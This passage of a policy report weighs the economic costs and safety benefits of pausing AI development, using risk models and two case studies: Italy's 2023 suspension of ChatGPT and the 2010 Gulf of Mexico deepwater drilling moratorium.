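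Growiec and Prettner think growth can explode only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold production back. If people stay in charge, growth is still faster than today and AI poses no extinction risk in their model. A rule that kept people in charge would therefore prevent explosive growth but still allow some of the extra growth.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development continues and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they make safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

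The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. The baseline assumes that AI carries a 1 percent extinction risk over the next decade and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only the welfare of people alive today.

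Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small or the money did little to reduce it. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post, doubts that money reliably reduces the risk, since many people who work on the problem accuse one another of making it worse.

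The same value of life gives a break-even test for a pause. Losing 1 percent of one year's GDP costs about $850 per American. At $10 million a life, a pause with that cost is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of death by at least about 1 in 12,000. A pause that cost 10 percent of GDP would have to lower it by about 1 in 1,200. The test doesn't require a value for γ or a forecast of growth decades ahead, but someone still has to judge whether the pause would reduce the risk by that much.

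### When a pause reduces the risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by Gan, models the reduction itself. Its scenario covers the 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. The numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the chance of catastrophe over that period is 75 percent if development proceeds at full speed.

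Gan adds up two kinds of hazard over time. State hazard builds up for every month that a model of a given capability exists, and step hazard comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. If the cumulative hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386.

Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause reduces the danger from later, more dangerous models. The developer's computing power quadruples during the pause, so the developer then does research twice as fast and spends less time at each later level of capability. The pause also adds danger, because the existing model stays in use for longer.

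In the first model, the state hazard is 0.00235 a month, so waiting 12 months at the start adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard. The faster progress afterwards reduces it by 0.201. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 70 percent.

If the developer pauses later, a more dangerous model stays in use during the pause. A later start barely changes how much the pause reduces risk afterwards, but it increases the risk during the pause. For a 12-month pause, the reduction afterwards equals the risk during the pause if it starts at month 12.8, and starting later raises the overall risk.

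Slowing development can also be worse than stopping it. Gan tests a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power and delays the end of development by a year. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer at every capability level, including the most dangerous ones. A regulator that prefers a slowdown to a pause because a slowdown disrupts the economy less would need evidence that the extra time produces useful safety research.

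When safety research works, it matters much more than catching up. In the scenario, a month of safety work at the usual effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If the developer pauses for 12 months at the start, moves the computing power for capability research to safety, and then repeats its original path a year late, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15 percent. Starting the pause later is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and lessons from weaker models partly stop applying. If productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best time to start is month 9.2, though starting at once does almost as well.

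Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan combines a cap on monthly risk with a 12-month limit on delay, and no policy can satisfy both if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At the assumed productivity, the least costly policy Gan considers that satisfies both limits costs customers 4.1 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but about half of that value over the first two years. An agency could make the same policy's losses look small or large by choosing a different period.

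Besides a pause, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking computing power for safety from customers, which doesn't delay development. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75 to 51 percent. The best pause reduces it further, but a regulator with a duty to find the least costly means would have to compare the two.

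### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave them all the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it with a risk x of killing everyone therefore raises their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the risk would have to be below 33 percent.

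Life expectancy is an average, so it hides the risk that most people would care about. Even with a 90 percent chance that everyone dies at once, it rises from 40 to 140 years.

Bostrom's later models allow for waiting while safety improves. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) expresses the trade-off as a rule that the launch should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing faster than people are dying of other causes. In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is less than ten years, and when the initial risk is low it is usually zero. Discounting the future makes the best delay longer, because the extra centuries of life count for less.

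About 62 million people die each year, around 0.75 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay saves lives overall only if it lowers the extinction risk by about 0.75 percentage points. If it would prevent a tenth of them, the required reduction is 0.075 points, which is still nine times the reduction needed to justify losing 1 percent of GDP.

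In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objects that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem and is nearly irrelevant to policy. Bostrom replies that it is one part of a fuller view. Leaving out future generations greatly changes the result, although governments also give them little weight in practice.

Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This resembles a pause on release more than a pause on training, so it would spare developers much of the disruption. But in Gan's scenario, a pause near the end is dangerous because the most capable model already exists. Bostrom's advice works best if developers can contain that model and learn much more from studying it than from studying its predecessors.

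### Recession and compute overhang

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm, including a recession after which people lose hope and fight harder over limited resources. Critics answer that the world was prosperous before advanced AI and doesn't depend on it. That is a good reply about the long run, but a country that can do well without a technology can still suffer when investment in it stops suddenly.

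Another worry is compute overhang, the computing power that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Gan finds that catching up lowers the risk, but this result assumes that the hazard of each step depends only on how far capability advances. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, catching up could raise the risk instead. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a lot of computing power unused and lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

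A pause can avoid this overhang by also restricting chips and research into better training methods, as MIRI's draft treaty would, but those restrictions add to the economic cost. The dangers of recession and overhang partly offset each other, because if investors stop building data centres, the recession is deeper but less computing power accumulates. A regulator that tried to protect investment during a pause would add to the overhang, and would need a plan for the extra computing power, such as lifting the restrictions in stages.

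Bostrom's other concerns are mostly about bad design or timing. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, exempt military projects, or become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Supporters reply that many of these are problems with a failed pause and give little reason to oppose a successful one. But a regulator can't be sure that a pause will succeed, so an estimate of what it would achieve has to include the chance that it fails.

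### What a regulator could use

Unlike any regulator, the planner in these models decides for the whole world, is obeyed by everyone, and takes growth, medicine and survival into account. An agency with a narrow safety mandate may not compare g with δ. The benefit-risk test in the FRONTIER Act would let the agency consider more, but it would still govern only one country, and rival countries could continue developing AI.

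The models also add up everyone's gains and losses, so a planner can accept a result that ruins some people. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from extra consumption and would accept more risk than rich people. No single γ suits both groups, so choosing one is a political decision, as is choosing how much weight to give future generations. Economists cannot settle these choices with data. A legislature could make them in the statute or leave them to the agency.

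The break-even test is easier to defend because it uses a value of life that American agencies already apply. A regulator could estimate a pause's cost, publish the reduction in risk that would justify that cost, and ask outside experts whether the pause would achieve it. Gan's work shows the need for evidence on how fast safety research lowers the danger and how well its results carry over to stronger models. An agency could study both without deciding what growth is worth.

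### Whether extinction makes ordinary costs irrelevant

Some people would not weigh economic losses against human extinction at all, because they think no loss of jobs or output matters next to it. Growiec and Prettner show that this is strictly true if the planner doesn't discount the future at all. A future in which humanity never dies out then has infinite value, and no finite loss can outweigh it. But every measure that makes such a future slightly more likely also has infinite value, so the planner has no way to choose between them.

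With finite values, whether a measure is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the probability of extinction. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, more than 100 times the country's yearly GDP. Lowering the probability by one percentage point is therefore worth $34 trillion to Americans alone. A loss of 0.3 percent of GDP, about the size of the Capital Economics estimate for an AI pullback, is around $90 billion, which is small by comparison. But a measure that lowers the probability by one in a million is worth only $3.4 billion, too little to justify a $90 billion loss.

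The claim is therefore close to right for a pause that clearly prevents a substantial risk, but wrong for one whose effect is tiny or unknown. The economic costs of a pause can also change the risk. If a pause puts enough people out of work, voters may force the government to end it early, just when developers have the most unused computing power.

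## Italy's 2023 suspension of ChatGPT and its measured effects

The estimates so far come from economic models. People in Italy lost normal access to ChatGPT for four weeks in the spring of 2023, and researchers used the interruption to measure how losing an AI product affects work and share prices. The Italian authority was enforcing privacy law, and OpenAI kept developing new AI models throughout.

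### The order and its aftermath

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat histories and personal information to others. Ten days later, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The order temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) restates the grounds for the order: OpenAI had not told people it was using their data, had no legal basis for training models on it, and did not check users' ages, and ChatGPT gave out inaccurate personal information.

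The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT for everyone in Italy.

OpenAI and the authority met by video on 5 April. Six days later, the authority set nine conditions, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to have the order suspended. For example, it had to explain how it trained models on personal data, let people object to this, and ask users their age. A plan for verifying ages and an information campaign in the Italian media could come later. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. A 2026 assessment by the Cross-Border Data Forum credits the order with quick, concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

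In November 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month media campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Italian authority should have sent the case to Ireland (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company based in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority, and the Irish regulator had confirmed in February 2024 that it was OpenAI's lead authority.

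That point settled the appeal. According to the news site PPC Land, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga noted that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. The court also did not decide whether the penalties were proportionate, and it did not review the 2023 suspension. To suspend ChatGPT again today, the Italian authority would probably have to use the GDPR's urgency procedure, which allows provisional measures for up to three months.

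### What the authority could consider

The GDPR aims to protect people's rights over their data and to let personal data move freely within the EU. It does not require authorities to consider jobs, growth or competitiveness before they suspend a service, but it does require proportionality. Its preamble says that authorities should avoid unnecessary costs and excessive inconvenience for those affected, and that data protection must be balanced against other rights, including the freedom to conduct a business.

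The authority could therefore consider the harm to OpenAI, and arguably the harm to users who lost the service. But proportionality mainly concerns whether a milder measure would give the same protection, and does not require the authority to weigh privacy against Italy's economic output.

In explaining its April decision, the authority mentioned only the rights and freedoms of users and of people whose data OpenAI had collected. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, raised the economic objection, saying that many companies and start-ups were using ChatGPT and that Italy would fall behind other European countries (quoted in Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*).

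Of the four duties, the authority came closest to meeting the duty to choose the least costly means. It replaced a complete halt with conditions that let the service return, initially accepted users' own statements of their age, and let OpenAI choose between two legal bases for training. But its reasons contain no comparison of costs, and it imposed the strictest measure before trying milder ones. It gave no estimate of the economic effects, gave no sign of having weighed them, and offered no compensation to the people and firms that lost access.

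### Programmers' output

Two teams used public records from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in nearby countries. If output changed more in Italy than elsewhere, they attributed the difference to the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) gave a first result before ChatGPT had returned. A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced it with a larger study. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole block and the four weeks after it.

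| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first study | Kreitmeir and Raschky, later study | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | About 8,200 | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time studied after the block began | Five working days | Four working days | Eight weeks |
| Overall output | No clear change, apart from a two-day fall in releases | No clear change | Down 6.4% during the block |
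| Output of less experienced programmers | No clear change | Up about 8% | Down 15.2% during the block |

The abstract of the first study reports that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent for two days. That figure covers only releases (finished versions of a program that others can download) by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day, 2.4 percent of these users published a release. On the first two working days of the block, the Italian rate fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the other countries. The group included about 960 Italians, so about a dozen fewer published a release each day. The gap was no longer significant over the next three working days.

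Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had spent those two days finding ways around the block. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs were an estimated 52 points higher on a 100-point index than they would have been without the block. The effect faded over the next three days, presumably because people had found what they needed. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9 percent over the week.

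The larger study measured whether each person produced anything on a given day. It found no clear change overall, and its margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 4 percent. Less experienced programmers produced more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was making mistakes that beginners could not recognise, though it may have just distracted them. Experienced programmers kept up their output but resolved fewer reported problems.

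Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners, whose output fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. They argue that a few days are too short to show the effects on software projects, which take weeks. But they estimate that output across all programmers fell by about 8 percent in the first week, so the longer period can't be the whole explanation. One team defined beginners as the newest half of accounts, and the other as the newest quarter. The teams also measured output differently, with one recording whether people contributed at all and the other counting their contributions. Until these results are reconciled, it is unclear whether the block helped or harmed beginners.

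Even the larger estimate, a fall of 6.4 percent over four weeks, is modest, equal to a little more than one lost working day per programmer. Copilot, a separate code-completion tool, stayed available, but Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that many people switched to it. Both teams counted only public projects, some of them run by volunteers, so neither measured the effect on ordinary companies.

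### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 similar firms elsewhere in Europe. They treated firms in information and professional services as highly exposed to generative AI, because ChatGPT can help with many tasks in those industries. During the block, the shares of exposed Italian firms did about 9 percent worse than expected from the comparison. Smaller and younger firms also did worse than larger and older ones, which the researchers take to mean that ChatGPT had been helping the smaller and younger firms compete. They found no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole.

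A fall of 9 percent is far too large to reflect four weeks of lost work. If a firm's shares are worth 15 times its yearly profit, earning nothing for four weeks and then returning to normal would reduce its value by only about 0.5 percent. Investors may have expected more restrictions, which would explain why the shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. An unrelated problem at a few large Italian technology firms could also explain the fall, since the calculation gives larger firms more weight. Exposed firms had not reacted in the same way to bad news about Italy's credit rating in 2022, which makes a general weakness in these firms less likely but doesn't rule out a coincidence in April 2023.

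The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy published fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian firms, and their forecasts became less accurate. This comparison is more convincing because both groups followed the same companies. The effect was larger among analysts whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use, as one would expect if losing ChatGPT was the cause.

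### From a blocked product to a development pause

The Italian case most resembles an emergency order against one model under the FRONTIER Act. It suggests that such an order might do users little harm in its first month if they can find substitutes or evade it. The measured effects are averages across people who lost access to ChatGPT and people who still used it through a VPN, so an effective block would probably do more harm.

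Evasion also reduces the protection a block provides. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) found that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries where it was banned than where it was allowed. The bans therefore failed to keep ChatGPT out of research, though they didn't necessarily encourage its use, since scientists in those countries may need more help writing in English.

A pause on training new models would let users keep the tools they have, so most of their losses would build up over years instead of appearing on the first day. If every country paused, researchers would have no unaffected country for comparison. Evading the pause would also be harder, because a developer cannot train a frontier model elsewhere just by using a VPN.

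Investors' reaction may be more relevant. If Italian shares fell because investors feared further restrictions, a short order can have a lasting cost when nobody knows what will follow it. Similarly, in Bayesian Investor's model of a two-year pause, the rules investors expected afterwards mattered much more than the length of the pause. The Italian authority published its conditions for ChatGPT's return within two weeks, but investors could not tell from them how it would treat the next AI product. Italy has since banned the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that ban was still in force when the Cross-Border Data Forum wrote its assessment.

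### Dependence on AI since 2023

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and OpenAI has since reported more than 900 million, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. People have also come to rely on AI for more of their work. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble repeating an experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers because more of them refused to take part if they might have to work without it, though lower pay for participants probably contributed. The people who refuse are probably those AI helps most, so an experiment without them understates how much losing AI would slow programmers down.

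In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without language models for four days. The participants postponed or abandoned some tasks, accepted lower quality in others, and were surprised by how long everything took. They also felt that they understood their work better and that it was more their own. The researchers had chosen people who depended heavily on AI, so the results are weak evidence about the average worker. The participants also knew when they would get their tools back, which made tasks easier to postpone.

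Outages provide evidence on a larger scale. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026, and compared it with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain, that show when traders release new automated trading programs and when their existing programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing a new program falls to about two-thirds of its usual level. It is about as low two days later and rebounds on the third day. Existing programs trade as usual.

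This resembles the brief fall in releases that Kreitmeir and Raschky first reported in Italy, and suggests that a short interruption mostly delays new software. But the traders' existing programs run without AI, while a company that uses a model to answer its customers would lose that service at once. Its staff might cope better than expected. Wu cites research in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down.

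Users now have more alternatives than Italians did in 2023, when ChatGPT had few rivals. If a regulator suspended one model today, many customers could move to another, such as an open model. Customers who had built products around the suspended model would need longer, because they would have to test the replacement and adapt their software. The economic cost of an emergency order would therefore depend heavily on how many customers could switch quickly and whether the order also covered the models they would switch to.

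## The 2010 Gulf of Mexico drilling moratorium: predicted and observed job losses

Italy's order interrupted one product from one company, but in 2010 the US government stopped a whole industry from drilling new deepwater oil wells in the Gulf of Mexico while it worked out how to make drilling safer. Oil companies could keep producing from existing wells, much as AI companies could keep selling existing models during a pause on training.

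### Two orders and an early end

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP off Louisiana, killed eleven workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month suspension of new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, which halted work on 33 rigs. Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana later said that the moratorium had "created a second economic disaster", according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, an account by the national commission that investigated the spill.

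Companies that supplied the rigs with boats and shipyard services sued, and on 22 June a federal judge blocked the moratorium. The government asked the Fifth Circuit appeals court to restore it during the appeal. The court refused on 8 July because drilling still showed no sign of restarting after the judge's ruling, so the government could not show that waiting would do irreparable harm.

On 12 July, Salazar replaced the order with a second one, due to run until 30 November. It defined the banned drilling by equipment instead of water depth, Dittrick reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. The Fifth Circuit then declined to rule on whether the judge had rightly blocked the first order, because Salazar had withdrawn it.

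Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early, but companies also needed new permits, which the government did not issue until early 2011. The New American, a conservative magazine, criticized the administration for this delay. The formal pause lasted four and a half months, but companies that needed a new permit waited about nine months in total.

### What the court found wrong

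The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act lets the Interior Department suspend operations that threaten serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment. This test does not mention costs. But the act also says offshore resources should be available for "expeditious and orderly development", subject to environmental safeguards, so the department's mandate covered more than safety.

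In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana considered whether the order was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual standard for reviewing decisions by US agencies. Under this standard, a judge may not substitute his judgment for the agency's, but the agency must explain how the evidence led to its decision. Judge Martin Feldman thought the department would probably fail this test.

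The department had based the order on a 30-day safety review. Feldman found many of the review's recommendations compelling but could not see how they justified such a broad halt. The review discussed the risks of drilling below 1,000 feet, while the order applied from 500 feet. The review did not state how long the new safety measures would take, so it gave no basis for choosing six months. It also did not analyse the danger from the 33 rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion. Feldman saw no sign that Salazar had considered a narrower measure, such as suspending each rig until it met the new requirements.

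The review's summary also implied that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, but eight of them publicly disagreed with it. The draft they had seen proposed halting only exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet.

To block an order before a full trial, a judge must find that the plaintiffs will probably win, that they face irreparable injury, that this injury outweighs the harm to the other side, and that blocking the order will not harm the public interest. Economic harm mattered mainly to the last three findings, for which Judge Feldman relied on lost contracts, jobs and energy supplies, and on the prospect of rigs leaving for other parts of the world.

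He wrote that a suspension based on a rational reading of the evidence could outweigh the economic damage, and he did not hold that jobs mattered more than the risk of another spill. In judging whether the order was legal, he considered the economy only when he noted that nothing showed Salazar had balanced safety against the policy of developing leases.

The second order gave three reasons for a pause. The department needed time to introduce safety measures, the industry needed ways to contain an out-of-control well, and the BP spill was using all the available response equipment. Salazar could end the suspension early if these problems were solved. An AI regulator would face similar questions about why it had chosen a particular computing threshold or number of months, and would be wise to answer them in the order itself.

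### The forecasts

A group of federal agencies published *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* in September 2010, more than three months after the first order. It compares its own estimate with earlier ones by the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, an industry association, and David Dismukes of Louisiana State University. The table adds two estimates by Joseph Mason, a finance professor also at Louisiana State. All the figures cover the Gulf Coast states.

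| Estimate | Jobs lost |
|---|---|
| Louisiana Mid-Continent Oil and Gas Association | 30,000 to 46,000 |
| Dismukes | 35,000 |
| MMS | 23,000 |
| Mason, September | 19,536 |
| Federal report, September | 8,000 to 12,000 |
| Mason, July | 8,169 |

Mason (2010), in *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium on Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration*, also predicted that the Gulf states would lose $2.1 billion in output and $487 million in wages. According to The Hayride's *Author estimates economic after-effects could be worse*, the study was commissioned by the American Energy Alliance, an advocacy group whose president criticised the moratorium for cutting jobs. Mason called the consequences "catastrophic", yet his first job estimate is at the bottom of the government's range. E&P Magazine (2010) reported his worst case of more than 400,000 jobs lost nationwide, but that was for a permanent ban.

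The federal economists expected that, on average, 31 of the 46 deepwater rigs that were in the Gulf in April would stop work, including four that would leave the region. They assumed that an idle rig would cost its operator about half as much as a working one, because the operator would still pay the lease but would buy few supplies. After adding back the wages that workers would receive from other sources, they estimated that spending would fall by $1.8 billion over six months.

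The economists then converted spending into about 19,500 jobs, at $92,136 per job. This conversion assumes a permanent change in an otherwise unchanged economy. Since the pause was temporary and the clean-up was bringing money into the region, they kept only 40 to 60 percent of that estimate. They admitted they did not know the right reduction, so the official range depends heavily on their judgment.

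Mason's September estimate equals the federal method's result without that reduction. Van Ryan (2010), in *New Study*, a post for the American Petroleum Institute, described it as 40 to 60 percent higher than the official figure, but it is 63 to 144 percent higher. The two sides seem to have agreed about the lost spending but disagreed about how employers would respond to a temporary loss.

### What happened to employment

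The federal economists looked at the five Louisiana parishes (counties) that depended most on offshore drilling. Employment there rose by 0.7 percent between April and July, about the same as in the state and the country. The unemployment rate rose by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points statewide. By mid-September, 820 people receiving unemployment insurance in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas had linked their claims to the moratorium, out of more than 300,000 claims.

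These figures could miss real losses. Self-employed people could not claim unemployment insurance, and about 260,000 people worked in the five parishes, so a loss of one or two thousand jobs would be hard to see, though a loss of tens of thousands would be visible.

In 2014, the economist Joseph Aldy, who had worked on energy policy in the Obama White House, published *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium*. He compared changes along the Gulf Coast with changes in places that neither the spill nor the moratorium had affected. Employment and wages rose in Louisiana's coastal parishes relative to those places, especially in the parishes that depended on oil. Employment fell in Florida's Gulf Coast counties, mainly those south of the Panhandle. Hotel employment, sales taxes and air arrivals followed the same pattern, which suggests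 that Florida lost tourists while clean-up workers came to Louisiana.

Aldy's study measures the combined effect of the spill, the clean-up and the moratorium. It rules out the regional collapse that some had predicted, but it can't show that the moratorium caused no job losses, because clean-up work may have offset them. BP said it had spent more than $8 billion on the response in the moratorium's first three months. Drilling spending fell by about $1 billion over the same period, according to the federal report. Not all of BP's money stayed in the region, but even a quarter of it would have been about twice the fall in drilling spending. A pause on AI training would bring no such spending unless the government or the companies arranged it, for example by paying for more safety research.

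The second reason for the small losses would apply better to AI. Earlier forecasts assumed that companies would lay off almost all the rig workers, but most companies kept their crews and used the time for maintenance and upgrades. Skilled workers are expensive to replace, and the companies expected to need them again within six months. The federal economists learned this in confidential conversations with companies that had information on more than half of the large floating rigs. Those companies had little reason to understate the moratorium's harm to them.

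The economists estimated that about 2,000 of the 9,700 rig workers lost their jobs or left the region. Nearly half of that figure comes from the four rigs expected to leave. The economists counted every job on those rigs as lost to the Gulf, although many workers probably moved with them. By 10 September, 41 of the 46 rigs were still in the Gulf. Most operators had long-term leases and had to keep paying for their rigs wherever the rigs were. AI developers could move more easily in one respect, since they could rent computing power abroad without shipping anything.

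The forecasts also compared the moratorium with normal drilling, although companies would probably have drilled less after the explosion even without one. Estimates for an AI pause ordered after a serious accident would have the same problem.

The lost oil production was small and mostly temporary. The federal economists expected the Gulf to produce about 82,000 fewer barrels a day in 2011, or 1.5 percent of US output, but the oil stayed in the ground for companies to extract later. They assumed companies would get permits as soon as the moratorium ended, but companies did not. They had warned that permit delays and new rules could have a much larger long-term effect than the moratorium.

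### Who paid

The companies that leased the rigs probably bore the largest direct cost. Under the federal economists' assumptions, six months of lease payments for the idle rigs that stayed in the Gulf would total about $1.6 billion. Part of that money paid the crews, so it also served as private compensation.

BP set up a $100 million fund for rig workers who lost income because of the moratorium. The fund was separate from the company's $20 billion compensation fund, and BP called it a voluntary donation and "a gesture of good will", according to *BP to set aside $100 million for unemployed rig workers* (Driver, 2010). A Louisiana charity offered grants of $3,000 to $30,000. In the first round, only people who had worked on the 33 halted rigs could apply (Claims Journal, 2010).

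The charity expected up to 9,000 applications. With nine days left to apply, it had received 356, because so many employers had kept their workers (Claims Journal). Maximum grants for all 356 applicants would have totaled less than $11 million. The charity therefore planned a second round for people who supported the rigs, such as supply-boat crews.

The first round of aid was aimed at rig workers, although the federal economists expected most of the losses to fall on suppliers, especially small businesses that couldn't afford to pay idle staff. Dozens of small business owners and other witnesses had described the effects at two earlier hearings, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-1172*. But a supplier's losses are harder to verify than a rig worker's, since its customers may have left for other reasons and it may have earned money from the clean-up. After an AI pause, a fund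 for developers' employees could make the same mistake, because developers would have good reason to keep their researchers while electricians and small contractors lost work.

### Compensation or a shorter pause

Mason's July figures imply average wages of about $60,000 for each lost job, so replacing the wages from 8,000 to 12,000 jobs would have cost between $480 million and $720 million. BP's fund could have covered between a seventh and a fifth of that amount. BP spent more than ten times as much as those wages on the clean-up in three months. If the moratorium lowered the chance of a second spill of that size by nine percentage points, the expected saving in clean-up costs would have covered all the lost wages, but not the cost of the idle rigs.

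A shorter pause helps people whom a compensation scheme would overlook, without the government having to identify them. It also lets production restart, which compensation can't do, but it brings back the danger sooner. In July, all the equipment for fighting a spill was already at BP's well, so if drilling had resumed and caused a second blowout, there would have been almost no response. Paying idle workers would not have created that risk. BP permanently sealed its well in September, and Salazar ended the moratorium the next month.

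While the danger remains, compensation is the better answer to lost wages, because it lets the regulator decide on safety without weighing it against jobs. But grants to laid-off workers don't save suppliers from bankruptcy, and generous ones might encourage employers to lay people off. The government could pay employers to keep their staff, but in the Gulf much of that money would have gone to companies that kept them anyway.

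Some delay, however, does economic harm without improving safety. Companies told the federal economists that they could not keep their crews through a longer halt, so the wait for permits after October put at risk jobs that had survived the moratorium. A regulator can shorten the wait by publishing its new requirements early and hiring enough people to review applications. It can also let each company restart once it complies, which is close to the alternative Feldman thought Salazar should have considered.

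### Why the Minerals Management Service was split up

Before the spill, MMS leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue, and regulated their safety. On 19 May 2010, nine days before the first suspension, Salazar announced that he would split up the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". Revenue collection moved to a separate office that October, and a year later the department split leasing and safety between two bureaus.

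Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, gives the usual explanation for the agency's failure. MMS had a conflict of interest because it collected revenue from the drilling it oversaw, which gave it a reason not to stop that drilling. It granted hundreds of exemptions from its rules and let companies draft rules that suited them.

Carrigan argues in *Structured to Fail?* (2012) that revenue collection had much less to do with the failure. The Interior Department created MMS in 1982 because its predecessor had neglected revenue, and it put revenue collection and drilling regulation in separate divisions. The revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and the drilling regulators near the Gulf, and the two divisions had trouble even sharing production data. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan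 told a seminar that, if anything, regulation had interfered with revenue collection.

The agency's worst scandals also occurred mostly on the revenue side, where investigators found that staff had accepted gifts from oil companies and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. But an investigation Carrigan describes found that staff in the Lake Charles office, which oversaw drilling, had accepted meals, sports tickets, and hunting and fishing trips. This weakens this part of the argument, because many inspectors there had worked for oil companies and had grown up with the people they inspected, and moving revenue collection elsewhere would not have changed those friendships.

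Carrigan gives more weight to outside pressure. Congress, presidents and the public wanted more domestic oil, and for most of the agency's history Congress paid little attention to its safety regulation. The agency's funding also favoured revenue collection. An agency with a single mission would have faced the same pressure to let companies drill.

This defence applies much more to revenue collection than to leasing. MMS promoted offshore development and regulated safety in the same division because two agencies had coordinated these tasks badly in the past. Carrigan accepts that this made it easier for MMS to favour development when politicians wanted it. He also finds that US regulators that also have other functions perform worse on average, though some tasks need so much coordination that separating them can do more harm than good. Carrigan recounts in *Reform in Real Time* that, before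 the spill, reformers had wanted to bring the government's work on oil and minerals closer together.

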